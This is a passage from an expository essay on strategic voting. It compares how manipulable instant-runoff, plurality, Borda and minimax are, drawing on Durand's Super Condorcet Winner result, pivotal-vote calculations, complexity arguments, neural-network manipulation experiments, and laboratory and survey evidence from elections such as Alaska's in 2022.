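| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| Borda | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 25% | 40% | 73% |

The figure of 1/7 for minimax comes from burying. Suppose a group wants to elect D instead of candidate 1. Its members already rank D above 1, so they cannot add to D's vote against 1, which is (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate, but they can rank 1 below some third candidate, E. Against E, candidate 1 then keeps only the voters who prefer 1 to both D and E, namely the bloc and a third of the random voters, or θ + (1 − θ)/3. This is less than (1 − θ)/2 when θ is below 1/7, however many candidates there are. Candidate 1 then loses to E more heavily than D loses to candidate 1, and D can win.

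The Borda count gives the bloc much less protection. Each voter in the bloc gives candidate 1 just one point more than the bloc's second choice. A manipulator who ranks that second choice first and candidate 1 last gives the second choice *m* − 1 points more than candidate 1. With ten candidates, that margin is nine points, so candidate 1 is safe only if the bloc includes about 73% of the voters.

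### Why IRV resists manipulation

Under IRV, even a very small bloc protects candidate 1 in a large electorate, because it makes candidate 1 a Super Condorcet Winner, Durand's term for a candidate whose first-choice share is above average in every subset of candidates that includes them. Such a candidate is the favorite of more than half of voters when facing any one rival, more than a third when facing any two, more than a quarter when facing any three, and so on. An ordinary Condorcet winner only has to beat each rival one-on-one.

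A Super Condorcet Winner, W, always wins a sincere IRV count, and no group of voters who prefer another candidate, X, to W can elect X by ranking insincerely. The group may be able to control which candidates drop out first, but X has to stay in the count to win. In any round where W and X both remain, the voters who like W best of the remaining candidates prefer W to X, so none of them belongs to the group and their ballots still count for W. Because W is a Super Condorcet Winner, these voters make up more than 1/*k* of the electorate when *k* candidates remain. IRV eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes, who can't have more than the average of 1/*k*. W therefore survives every round in which X remains, and X can't win.

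As the proof shows, the definition has to cover every subset because manipulators could change which candidates remain at each stage. An honest count passes through only one sequence of remaining candidates, but W must also be safe in any other sequence the manipulators could produce.

In Durand's model, among any *k* candidates that include candidate 1, candidate 1 can expect votes from the whole bloc plus 1/*k* of the random voters, so its expected share of all votes is above 1/*k* whenever there is a bloc. In a small electorate, random variation could cancel the advantage of a tiny bloc, but the chance of this falls toward zero as the number of voters grows.

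In the second electorate, B is a Condorcet winner but not a Super Condorcet Winner, because B's 29 first choices are below the three-candidate average of 33⅓. That shortfall left B open to the push-over.

With three candidates, a Super Condorcet Winner is a Condorcet winner with more than a third of first choices, which Green-Armytage had already proved is enough for immunity. With more candidates, Durand's condition is easier to meet than Green-Armytage's. In a field of six, a candidate with 20% of first choices could still qualify, provided they gain enough votes as rivals are eliminated, whichever rivals those are.

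In this model, the bloc gives candidate 1 extra first choices as well as extra head-to-head support. The model produces a candidate like C in the first electorate, whom many voters rank second and few rank first, only by chance. IRV's threshold of zero therefore applies to electorates with one generally strong candidate, and the one-dimensional simulations give reason not to apply it to all others.

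### When no candidate has an advantage

If there is no bloc, voters are divided almost evenly among all the rankings and candidates win by tiny margins, so many theorists regard impartial culture as close to a worst case. Roughly half the electorate prefers any given rival to the winner, and under most rules that is far more voters than a group needs to change the result. As the electorate grows, the manipulation rates of plurality, the Borda count and minimax all approach 100%.

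De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) proved in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that IRV is an exception for any number of candidates. Its rate approaches 16.9% with three candidates, 34.7% with four and 49.9% with five. The runoff is equivalent to IRV with three candidates, but its rate approaches 100% with four or more. IRV's rate also rises to 88% with ten candidates and 96% with fourteen, and it approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows.

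The proof relies on the Super Condorcet Winner. IRV can be immune without one, but in a very large electorate under impartial culture, it almost certainly isn't. If no such candidate exists, the winner falls slightly short of average in some subset of candidates. Because all the candidates are nearly level, a relatively small number of voters can make those outside this subset drop out first. A few more can then even out the votes of the winner's remaining rivals, so that each is just ahead of the winner, who drops out. The manipulation rate is therefore the probability that no Super Condorcet Winner exists, which de Panafieu and colleagues could calculate.

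### Movie ratings and American elections

Real voters do not rank at random, and two datasets give some idea of how much this matters. The first consists of Netflix customers' ratings of movies, from one to five stars. In each of its 2,243 base profiles, the candidates are 3 to 11 movies and the voters are at least 1,000 customers who rated them. The second consists of ballots that FairVote collected from 162 American elections, which had 3 to 11 candidates and up to 299,107 voters.

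Neither source contains complete rankings. Netflix customers often gave two movies the same number of stars, and many American voters left candidates unranked. Durand broke the ties and filled in the missing places at random, several times for each base profile. This produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
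| Profiles with a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Profiles in which no group could manipulate IRV | 95.87% | 96.30% |

A Super Condorcet Winner thus accounts for about 98% of the profiles in which IRV is immune in the Netflix data, and more than 99% in the FairVote data. This is good evidence that Durand's explanation is right. An average share is easy to reach for a candidate who is at all popular, so it makes sense that most elections have someone who reaches it.

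The test also supports the model's ordering of the rules. With five candidates, the thresholds put most rules in nearly the same order as their manipulation rates in both collections, even though the rates are much lower for elections than for movies. The main exceptions were Coombs' rule and the Bucklin rule, which ranks candidates mainly by their median position on the ballots. Durand found that the runoff's manipulation rate in the Netflix data starts equal to IRV's and rises above minimax's between seven and eight candidates, while the theory predicts that this happens at nine. IRV's rate stays below 12% throughout.

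The FairVote percentages are less precise than they look. IRV was manipulable in 3.7% of the profiles, or about six elections out of 162. Completing the same ballots 62 times does not add new elections. In more than a third of the profiles, one candidate has an outright majority of first choices. No group can defeat such a candidate under IRV or plurality, so these races provide little evidence of how IRV performs in a close contest between three strong candidates.

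Filling in the rankings at random is also questionable. In an election like Alaska's, a voter who ranked only Palin would be treated as equally likely to prefer Peltola or Begich, although Palin and Begich were both Republicans. This pushes such voters toward an even split between any two candidates they left unranked, and it treats people who may have had no further preferences as possible members of a coalition. Depending on the election, this could raise or lower the measured rate. The ballots may also have been strategic, which would make them a poor guide to voters' sincere preferences.

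### Does a low rate make a rule better?

Some of the elections that count against IRV are also ones where strategic voting would have helped a group of voters. Whenever IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner, as in a center squeeze like Alaska's, the majority who prefer that candidate to the IRV winner could have elected the Condorcet winner by compromising, that is, by all ranking that candidate first.

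If no group of voters could have manipulated an IRV election, no majority preferred another candidate to the winner, so, barring exact ties, the winner was the Condorcet winner. IRV must therefore have elected the Condorcet winner in at least 95.87% of the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote profiles. By Condorcet's standard, the low manipulation rate is evidence that sincere IRV results were usually good in these data.

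The comparison with minimax is less straightforward. When minimax elects a Condorcet winner, any successful manipulation replaces that candidate with one a majority likes less. Under IRV, a manipulation can do the same, as in the second electorate, or it can correct the result, as in the first. A manipulation rate counts both kinds. Green-Armytage treated the effect of strategy on voters' welfare as a separate question, which needs its own simulations.

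Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, showed that almost all the classical rules become less manipulable if officials first check for a Condorcet winner and use the original rule only when there is none. A reformer can therefore elect Condorcet winners and reduce manipulability together. Adding the check to IRV never makes a non-manipulable election manipulable. If an IRV election is not manipulable, its winner W is the Condorcet winner. A group that prefers X to W may be able to hide W's status by burying W, but it cannot make X look like a Condorcet winner, because the majority who prefer W to X still rank them that way. The group can at most force an IRV count, which by assumption it cannot win.

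Manipulation rates also depend on the assumption that everyone outside the group keeps voting sincerely. The second electorate counts as manipulable under minimax even though B's supporters could respond to a burial by burying A. An election counts as manipulable even if the tactic works only with a very precise number of participants. Engardio's push-over in San Francisco left almost no room for error, while compromising by Palin's supporters in Alaska left a great deal. Both elections count equally in a manipulation rate, which does not measure how much one voter could expect to gain from joining in.

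For these reasons, de Panafieu and colleagues prefer to read the rate as a measure of regret after the vote. A high rate means that sincere voters will often see from the result that they could have had a better one by voting differently. It should not be read as a forecast of how often coalitions will form. Durand allows for reading it both as a weakness before an election and as a source of regret afterwards.

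Durand's thesis illustrates such regret with the French presidential election of 2002, which used two rounds. Jacques Chirac received 19.9% in the first round, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.9% and the Socialist Lionel Jospin 16.2%, with 13 others sharing the rest. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82.2%. Some polls suggested that Jospin would have beaten any opponent in the second round. If they were right, a majority of voters preferred Jospin to Chirac and could have elected him in the first round by all voting for him. Many on the left had reason to wish they had voted differently.

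The thesis sums up this attitude in a section title, "Manipulation is good. Manipulability is bad." On this view, voters who act strategically do nothing wrong, but a good rule would make strategy unnecessary. Durand concludes that when an election is manipulable, manipulating it should be easy, contrary to the common idea that a rule is better if strategic ballots are hard to find. In the supporting example, 25 voters choose among 26 candidates, *a* to *z*. Each voter rejects one candidate, the candidate with the fewest rejections wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. All the voters like *z* best and *a* least. If they are sincere, they all reject *a*, and *b* wins, although every voter considers *b* the second-worst candidate. To elect *z*, each voter would have to reject a different candidate from *a* to *y*, and the difficulty of coordinating this protects nobody, since they all prefer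 *z* to *b*.

The argument is persuasive when the strategic result would be better for nearly everyone. It is weaker when a push-over or burial would replace a Condorcet winner, because the majority who would lose from the change have good reason to want these strategies to be difficult.

A rule with a manipulation rate of zero can still be bad. A dictatorship is immune to manipulation, and so is a rule that always elects the oldest candidate. Durand's 2026 paper concludes that "which rules to prefer depends largely on the number of candidates alone", but that holds only for someone who cares solely about manipulability. In the first electorate, minimax and the Borda count are immune, but the reason to favor their winner, C, is that a majority prefers C to each rival. That would be true even if some group had been able to change the result.

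## Can an individual voter foresee when insincerity pays?

Researchers calculate a manipulation rate with every ballot in view. A voter has to choose before the count, using polls and guesswork, and usually without knowing what like-minded voters will do. Her ballot matters only if it changes the winner. Voting theorists call a situation in which one ballot would do that a pivotal event. To value an insincere ballot, the voter multiplies the probability of each pivotal event by what she would gain or lose in it, and adds up the results:

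expected gain = Σ P(event) × [*u*(winner if she is insincere) − *u*(winner if she is sincere)].

Here *u* is utility, which measures how much she values each winner. The sum usually has both positive and negative terms, because a ballot that helps her in one close race can hurt her in another.

### How one ballot can decide an IRV count

Under plurality, a ballot is pivotal only if the top two candidates are within a vote of each other. Under IRV, a ballot can be pivotal in more ways. *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (Baltz, 2025) distinguishes direct pivotality, where ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, from indirect pivotality, where ranking one candidate makes another win.

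Baltz illustrates both with an unrealistic version of Alaska's 2022 House race. Of 240,000 voters, 120,000 rank Peltola first, and 60,000 rank Palin first and Peltola second. Another 30,000 rank the Libertarian Chris Bye first, Begich second and Palin third, and the last 30,000 rank Begich first, Bye second and Palin third. Bye loses every tie and Palin wins every tie. Bye drops out first, then Begich, and Palin wins the final after a tie at 120,000. One more ballot with Peltola first would elect Peltola directly. But one more ballot reading Bye > Begich > Palin, which leaves Peltola off entirely, would also elect Peltola. Begich would then drop out first instead of Bye, and Bye would rise to 60,001 votes. Palin, with 60,000, would drop out next, and Palin's ballots would go to Peltola.

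Baltz calculates the total chance that a ballot is pivotal by adding up the probabilities of pivotal events over every order in which candidates could drop out and every position on the ballot. Earlier formulas covered only three or four candidates. In Baltz's simulations of two kinds of artificial electorate, the chance of casting a decisive ballot was of a similar order of magnitude under IRV and plurality. Baltz suggests that the two rules may offer similar strategic opportunities. But a decisive ballot can be sincere, so comparing the incentives to be insincere requires working out how much better the best insincere ballot would do than the sincere one.

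### One voter's decision

A voter in the first electorate who prefers R > C > L is considering ranking C first. She expects first choices of 39% for L, 36% for R and 25% for C. Assume that L is sure to reach the final and that C would beat L there. Ranking C first cannot affect a final between R and L, because her ballot would count for R once C is eliminated. It matters only if R and C are so close that her ballot decides which of them is eliminated.

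If that happens, R would either have lost the final or won it. Let *p*₁ be the probability that her ballot decides who drops out and R would have lost to L. Ranking C first then gives her C instead of L. Let *p*₂ be the probability that her ballot decides who drops out and R would have beaten L. Ranking C first then costs her R and gives her C. Compromising pays if

*p*₁[*u*(C) − *u*(L)] > *p*₂[*u*(R) − *u*(C)].

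Suppose she values R at 1, C at 0.6 and L at 0. The condition becomes 0.6*p*₁ > 0.4*p*₂, so compromising benefits her if *p*₁/*p*₂ exceeds 2/3. This means that if R and C are level, R must have more than a 40% chance of losing to L. The threshold would be 10% for a voter who valued C at 0.9 and 80% for one who valued C at 0.2.

She can estimate that chance from a poll. Suppose polls put R behind L by 49% to 51% in a final, and the error in any lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of six percentage points and independent across contests. R then has a 63% chance of losing, and she should rank C first. If the polls had R ahead by 51% to 49%, the chance of losing would be 37%, and she should vote sincerely. The two leads differ by four points, which is less than the standard deviation of the error, so an ordinary poll can easily lead her to choose the wrong ballot.

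A single voter has little to gain from switching her vote. R is expected to lead C by 11 points in first choices, so they would nearly tie only if the polls were badly wrong. With 100,000 voters, the chance that her switch decides who drops out is about 1 in 40,000. Her expected gain is about six millionths of the difference to her between her favorite winning and her last choice winning. The small probability does not affect which ballot is better for her, because it multiplies both sides of the inequality, but it gives her little reason to work out which one that is.

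### More voters could gain, but by less

Eggers and Nowacki (2024) made this kind of calculation for real electorates in *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting*. They took voters' preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents in all. For each respondent, they found the ballot with the highest expected utility under plurality and under IRV, and measured how much better it was than the sincere ballot. They repeated the calculation with different assumptions about how accurately voters could predict the result and how many other voters were strategic.

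When voters had fairly precise beliefs and few others were strategic, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times higher under plurality than under IRV. The gap widened when beliefs were less precise and strategic voting was more common. But when beliefs were precise and other voters were sincere, the share of voters who could gain was higher on average under IRV, and much higher in some electorates.

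These findings are compatible because the average gain depends on both how many voters can benefit and how much each of them benefits. In the first electorate, C's supporters have a reason to be strategic under plurality, since C is expected to finish third and they could help decide between L and R. Under IRV, it is R's supporters who have a reason to be strategic. The table assumes 100,000 voters, the same polling error as before, and utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for every voter's first, second and third choices. It leaves out the slim chance that C would tie for first place under plurality.

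| | Plurality | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who gain by being insincere | C's supporters, 25% | R's supporters, 36% |
| Their best ballot | L or R, whichever they prefer | C > R > L |
| Chance that the change is decisive | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Expected gain for each of them | 35 millionths | 6 millionths |
| Average gain over all voters | 9 millionths | 2 millionths |

More people gain under IRV, but the average gain is about four times higher under plurality. The exact ratio depends on the invented numbers, but the reasons for the difference apply more generally. Under plurality, a vote for a candidate with no chance is wasted, and moving it to one of the leaders helps in the most likely case where one vote decides the outcome. Under IRV, that vote transfers automatically when the candidate is eliminated. An insincere ballot can help only by changing who is eliminated before the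 final round, and the same change may hurt if the voter's favorite would have won.

IRV can also give supporters of stronger candidates, who are more numerous, a reason to vote insincerely. In the second electorate, C's 26 supporters would be the ones to desert their favorite under plurality, but under IRV A's 45 supporters could gain by helping C eliminate B.

### Vague beliefs and strategic opponents

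Eggers and Nowacki found that the opportunities under IRV tend to disappear as voters' beliefs become less precise. R's supporter was confident that C would beat L, but suppose she is unsure about that too. If R and C are tied, sending C to the final is worth 0.6 times C's chance of beating L, while sending R is worth R's chance of beating L. A voter who knows nothing about either contest would treat the two chances as equal, so she should rank R first. Compromising helps her only if she has good reason to think C is much more likely than R to beat L.

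A push-over requires still better information. An A supporter in the second electorate gains by ranking C first if this eliminates B and A then beats C. But if C would have reached the final anyway, she has only moved a vote from A to C. With the same utilities, and with A sure to reach the final, the tactic is worthwhile if the standard deviation of the error in each lead is less than about 12 points. With larger errors, the risk of electing C outweighs the benefit of eliminating B.

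*The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof by McLennan that under any voting system, a voter can sometimes expect to do better by being insincere, even under various kinds of uncertainty. For example, the polls might describe the population perfectly, while the people who turn out are a random sample of it.

As more voters compromise, the incentive for others to do the same first grows and then fades, because strategic votes change which near ties are likely. If six of every hundred voters in the first electorate move from R to C, C leads R by 31 to 30, and one more switch is about five times as likely to be decisive as it was at the start. If 12 move, C leads by 37 to 24, a near tie is unlikely again, and the remaining R supporters have little reason to switch.

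A push-over can backfire if too many voters try it. If nine of A's 45 supporters rank C first, B is eliminated, and any further vote for C may elect C. A supporter of A who expects at least nine others to try the tactic therefore has reason to vote sincerely.

Under plurality, by contrast, a third candidate becomes even less likely to win when some supporters desert, which seems to give the remaining supporters more reason to leave. But this bandwagon isn't inevitable even under plurality. Myatt (2007) analyzed plurality elections in which strategic voting by others reduces a voter's own incentive to vote strategically. Eggers and Nowacki's comparison requires only that this incentive falls less under plurality than under IRV as strategic voting spreads.

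Their results support the claim that IRV reduces the pressure to vote strategically, at least compared with plurality. Their main analysis assumes voters have the same preferences under both rules, but the conclusions held when they let the rule affect preferences or the number of parties. The results do not support telling voters that a sincere ballot is always best.

### Does computational difficulty protect an election?

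Even a voter who knows how everyone else will vote has to work out which ballot to cast. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed that the difficulty of doing this might protect elections. They described a voting rule under which a computer can find the winner quickly but working out how to vote strategically, given the other ballots, is NP-complete, though many standard rules lack this protection.

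The Borda count shows why some rules are easy to manipulate. A voter who wants to elect X puts X first, then fills each following position with any remaining candidate who would not overtake X from that position. If at some point every remaining candidate would overtake X, no ballot she could cast would elect X. The method works because a candidate's score depends only on that candidate's own position on the ballot, and putting X first can only help X.

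Under IRV, whether a lower ranking counts depends on which candidates have been eliminated, and the ballot itself can change that. The best way to elect X may even be a push-over, which means ranking a weak candidate above X so that X faces an easier opponent. Carrasco and colleagues recount that Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that deciding whether a voter can manipulate this kind of count is NP-complete. Bartholdi and Orlin saw that this complexity could help by making manipulation harder, or hurt by confusing less sophisticated voters.

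The theorem offers no protection against strategic voting in a three-candidate race, because a voter has only six rankings to try. With ten candidates there are about 3.6 million, which a computer that knew the other ballots could still check. The list becomes too long to search only with 20 or so candidates, when it exceeds two quintillion rankings. Coalitions also face an NP-complete problem. The best exact method that de Panafieu and colleagues report for it takes time proportional to the number of possible rankings multiplied by the number of voters, which is manageable for three candidates even in a large city.

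*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of exhaustive search to grade language models as voters. In each small election, a program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would improve the result. The model sees everyone else's ballot, so the test measures how well it reasons about the rule without also testing how well it forecasts an election.

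Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence that typical cases are hard, even with many candidates. Carrasco and colleagues cite experiments by Walsh in which a computer quickly solved many instances of the IRV problem. *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) reduces large elections to smaller ones that a computer can handle, without making the search less accurate. It studies how a campaign could best use its effort to change ballots or bring in new voters. In ranked polling for the 2024 Republican presidential primary, several candidates would have done best by boosting another candidate instead of themselves.

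Carrasco and colleagues add a reason that applies particularly to large elections. One ballot is very unlikely to decide even one elimination, so the chance that it decides two is negligible. A voter can therefore ignore complicated ballots designed to affect several rounds, which removes much of the difficulty.

Carrasco and colleagues also estimated that one voter has more opportunities to gain by deciding an elimination with three candidates left than with four. In a model that treats every distribution of rankings as equally likely, the totals on their scale were 0.120 for the three-candidate round and 0.049 for the four-candidate round. In the earlier round, the voter also has to foresee, for each of two candidates, who will survive later if that candidate drops out, and she is unlikely to learn this from polls. They therefore suggest advising voters to forget about strategy in every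 round except the one with three candidates.

That advice greatly simplifies the voter's task. The arithmetic is easy, but she has to make difficult forecasts: which three candidates will remain, which two might be close to elimination, and how each of those two would do in the final.

### Learning to vote strategically from limited information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a strategic voter could achieve without knowing the other ballots. They trained over 100,000 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, to cast one voter's ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. The networks came in 26 sizes, and the researchers measured the difficulty of a strategy that helped the voter by how large a network had to be to learn it.

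Each network received the voter's utilities for the candidates and one kind of information about the electorate. There were six kinds:

- each candidate's number of first choices
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- the winner of each two-way contest
- the exact margin in each two-way contest
- the order of those margins by size
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone were sincere

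The network then chose among all possible rankings, including the sincere one. In training, Holliday and colleagues marked which rankings would have given the voter the best result. Afterwards they tested each network on thousands of new elections and measured its average gain over sincere voting, as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot and always chose the best ranking.

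The elections came from three models. In the first, voters' utilities were random and independent. In the second, voters and candidates had positions in a two-dimensional space of opinions. The third generated rankings that tended to resemble a common order. The eight voting methods were plurality, IRV, the Borda count, minimax and four other ways of combining rankings.

Borda was highly manipulable even by a network given only the winner of each two-way contest. IRV was quite resistant to manipulation with limited information, although the ideal manipulator could exploit it profitably. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, were the least manipulable of the eight methods overall. In the spatial model, even the best networks found no profitable strategy against either.

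Minimax resists manipulation by a lone voter well, even though coalitions can manipulate it much more often than they can manipulate IRV. A coalition can bury a rival with thousands of ballots, but one voter can reverse a two-way contest only if it is extremely close.

Information also helped more under some rules than others. Under IRV, networks given only the candidate who would win if everyone were sincere gained 30% to 40% as much as the ideal manipulator. Under minimax and Split Cycle, the same information led to a loss or almost no gain. Giving networks the exact two-way margins generally helped little more than giving them the winner of each two-way contest, except under Borda and Black's method, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner.

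More candidates gave the ideal manipulator more to gain, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain. The experiment gives little support for judging a rule's resistance to manipulation by its worst-case complexity. Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. The networks still learned to manipulate it profitably in two of the three models, though with no more than six candidates.

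These results apply best to committees. Ties are common with 5 to 21 voters, and the tie-breaking method significantly affected IRV when there were three candidates and an even number of voters. Only one voter was strategic, so the networks were not tested against others who might respond strategically. A network's failure to find a profitable ballot is also evidence, but not proof, that none exists, since a differently designed network might find one.

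The most relevant finding for someone following a real campaign may be that, in elections with six candidates, networks given the exact number of first choices for each candidate could profitably manipulate plurality, and perhaps Borda very slightly, but none of the other methods. An IRV strategist in a crowded race needs to know where ballots will go after each elimination, which a poll that asks only for a favorite doesn't show.

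## Do people vote strategically when they rank candidates?

Supporters of IRV often promise that it will end strategic voting. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, quote Britain's Electoral Reform Society as saying that there will be "no more tactical voting". An article from Rank the Vote, an American campaign group, describes the rule as "empowering voters to express their true preferences rather than being strategic". These claims are partly about incentives to vote strategically, which Eggers and Nowacki found to be weaker on average under IRV than under plurality. They are also about how people actually vote, which can't be inferred from incentives alone.

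### Working out what voters really prefer

A ballot does not reveal the preference behind it, so researchers need independent evidence of what the voter wants. They have three main ways to get it.

In a laboratory, researchers can pay participants according to who wins, so the researchers know which result each person should prefer. But the participants have no loyalty to the candidates and get no voting advice from newspapers or friends. In a survey, researchers can ask real voters which candidates they prefer and compare the answers with their votes. This depends on honest and stable answers, and someone who has decided to back a compromise candidate may start to describe that candidate as a favorite. Researchers can also compare voting under different rules, but the candidates and campaigns usually differ too.

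Some mismatches between preferences and ballots are just mistakes. Liu (2024), in *Vote to Give*, asked 426 students at an American university about their preferences among charities, then had them fill in a ranked ballot to check that they understood it. About 90% of the votes matched the stated preferences. The students had no polls to go by and little reason to be strategic, so counting every mismatch as strategy could wrongly classify about 10% of the votes as strategic.

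*Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) compares participants' votes for a single party in a real election with their rankings of the parties in a later survey. The researchers assumed that the top-ranked party was the true favorite, because nothing depended on the survey. Most participants had voted for that party, but some had voted for one they ranked lower, and a few for one they did not rank at all. This is reasonable evidence of strategic voting when people can name only one party. It can't show whether people would rank sincerely in a real election, because the method assumes that the survey rankings are sincere.

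### Five candidates on a line

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) reports on 23 laboratory sessions in France and Canada with 734 participants. Five candidates, A to E, stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant also had a position on the line, and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between that position and the winner's. Most groups had 21 voters, one at each position. Each group voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the results each time, so voters could learn which candidates had a chance of winning.

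Every group used plurality and a two-round runoff, and some also used approval voting or IRV. The researchers checked how well three models predicted the votes under plurality and the runoff. Sincere voters choose the nearest candidate. Strategic voters maximize their expected earnings, given accurate beliefs about how others will vote. Heuristic voters choose the nearest of the two or three leading candidates.

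Under plurality, the sincere model correctly predicted 69% of votes in the first election but only 45% in the fourth. The strategic vote is nearly always for the nearer of the top two candidates, and that rule predicted 80% of votes in the fourth election. In the runoff, participants also abandoned hopeless candidates, but most did not make more complicated calculations. For example, a voter at position 7 is closest to B. If C reaches the second round, C will win and the voter will earn 17 euros. If B and D reach it, either could win, and the voter will earn 16 euros on average. The voter should therefore choose C, but 80% of voters in this situation chose B.

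Only four sessions, with 84 participants, used IRV. Blais and colleagues found that voters reversed their true order of preference in about 9% of all candidate pairs on these ballots. They concluded that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple and sincerely when it is hard, as it is under IRV.

The 9% figure may understate how insincere the ballots were. A ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, so 9% is almost one reversed pair per ballot on average. If every participant had swapped their top two candidates and ranked the rest honestly, 90% of the pairs would have been in the right order, but no ballot would have been sincere. The researchers also did not work out each voter's best ballot under IRV, so they could not tell whether voting sincerely cost anyone money.

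C, the candidate in the center, was the Condorcet winner. C won 49% of the plurality elections but none of the IRV elections, because B and D took too many of the votes on either side. If a group of 21 had voted sincerely under plurality, C would have won only when both of the voters halfway between C and a neighbor chose C, which would happen about a quarter of the time. Strategic voting therefore seems to have helped plurality elect the Condorcet winner, and a simulation with sincere voters would have made plurality look worse than it was. But these results come from a single, perfectly symmetrical electorate, and the IRV result is based on only 16 elections.

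### A rule of thumb instead of sincerity

Dellis and Kröger tested whether the difficulty of working out a strategic ballot is enough to stop people from voting strategically. Their 104 participants, in Quebec City and Montreal, each voted alongside three computerized voters and saw those three ballots before filling in their own, so they had to work out the best ballot but did not have to guess how the others would vote. Every participant preferred A > B > C > D, and earned $40 if A won, $30 for B, $20 for C and $10 for D. Half the elections left out D. After passing a comprehension test, each participant voted in six situations under both IRV and the Borda count, with two attempts at each.

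The table shows the first attempts. The categories overlap, because the sincere ballot, for example, was sometimes also the best one.

| Type of ballot | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ballot | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Sincere ballot | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Top two candidates swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| Ballot most similar to the other three | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Participants found the best ballot less often under IRV, as the complexity argument predicts, but they were hardly more sincere. Many instead used a rule of thumb that Dellis and Kröger call lifting, which means ranking one's second choice first and one's first choice second. They did this almost twice as often as they voted sincerely.

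Lifting looks just like compromising, but participants did it about as often when it hurt them as when it helped. In one IRV election, the three computerized ballots were B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. With a sincere ballot, A could not win and C probably would, so the participant could expect $22.50. Putting B first raised this to $25. In another election, one ballot was B > A > C and two were C > A > B. A sincere ballot was worth $27.50, and putting B first reduced this to $25. Participants voted B > A > C 39.4% of the time in the first case and 35.6% in the second. Only 22.1% voted sincerely in the second case, although that was their best option. Sincerity was also best against the same three ballots under Borda, and 54.8% voted sincerely there.

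Many participants who cast a best ballot under IRV probably did so by luck. Dellis and Kröger found that under IRV, participants cast these ballots almost as often when they were not the best choice (34.4%) as when they were (35.4%). Under Borda, the shares were 20.4% and 49.2%. Seeing the result also did little to help under IRV, where participants who had cast a best ballot repeated it on the second attempt only 61.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% under Borda.

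Only two of the 104 participants found a best ballot on the first attempt in all 12 cases. In the IRV election where the ballot B > A > C lost money, they took more than three minutes on average to work out that they should vote sincerely.

Whether lifting counts as strategic voting depends on the definition. Dellis and Kröger define a strategic ballot as one that maximizes the voter's expected payoff, even if it is sincere. If trying to get a better result is enough to count as strategic, many of the participants who lifted B may have been strategic voters who miscalculated. Their mistake is understandable, since abandoning a trailing favorite for a stronger second choice is usually good strategy under plurality.

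Lifting may also explain the IRV ballots in the earlier experiment. Those ballots had an average of about one reversed pair each, which, as Dellis and Kröger point out, is what we would expect if participants often swapped their top two candidates. So the results of the two experiments agree more closely than their conclusions do.

The 20% sincerity rate is not a reliable estimate for public elections. With only four voters, one ballot can easily decide the result, and showing people all the other ballots encourages them to look for a strategy. Blais and colleagues suggest two more reasons why insincere voting may be more common in laboratories than in real elections. Their participants could learn by repeating the same election, and they had a clear order of preference among all five candidates. Many real voters may have one favorite and care little about the rest, so they have less reason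 to think about strategy.

### What voters say in surveys

Some voters had a plausible reason to compromise in Alaska's US Senate election in November 2022. Voters could rank up to four candidates, including Lisa Murkowski, the moderate Republican incumbent, and Kelly Tshibaka, a Republican whom Donald Trump had endorsed. A voter who preferred the Democratic candidate might have ranked Murkowski first for fear that she would otherwise be eliminated early and Tshibaka would win.

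In *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System*, Sinclair, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) surveyed 700 Alaskans in the two weeks before the election. They asked people to rank the candidates as they would on the ballot, to choose between candidates two at a time, and to say how they were approaching the decision. The two-way choices help detect insincere answers, because people who rank Murkowski first but would choose the Democrat over her have probably misstated their preferences.

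Among Democrats and independents, 21% said they had considered who could win and decided to rank Murkowski first. This suggests that some ordinary voters think about electability under IRV, although campaigners say voters no longer need to. But the 21% may include sincere votes, because a voter can consider electability and still conclude that Murkowski is the best candidate. Sinclair and colleagues found that many of those who ranked her first apparently did so sincerely.

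### Does a second chance make voters sincere?

Many countries elect presidents in a two-round runoff, so researchers have much more survey evidence about that rule than about IRV. Supporters of the runoff make a similar promise, that people can vote for their favorite in the first round because they can choose between the finalists in the second.

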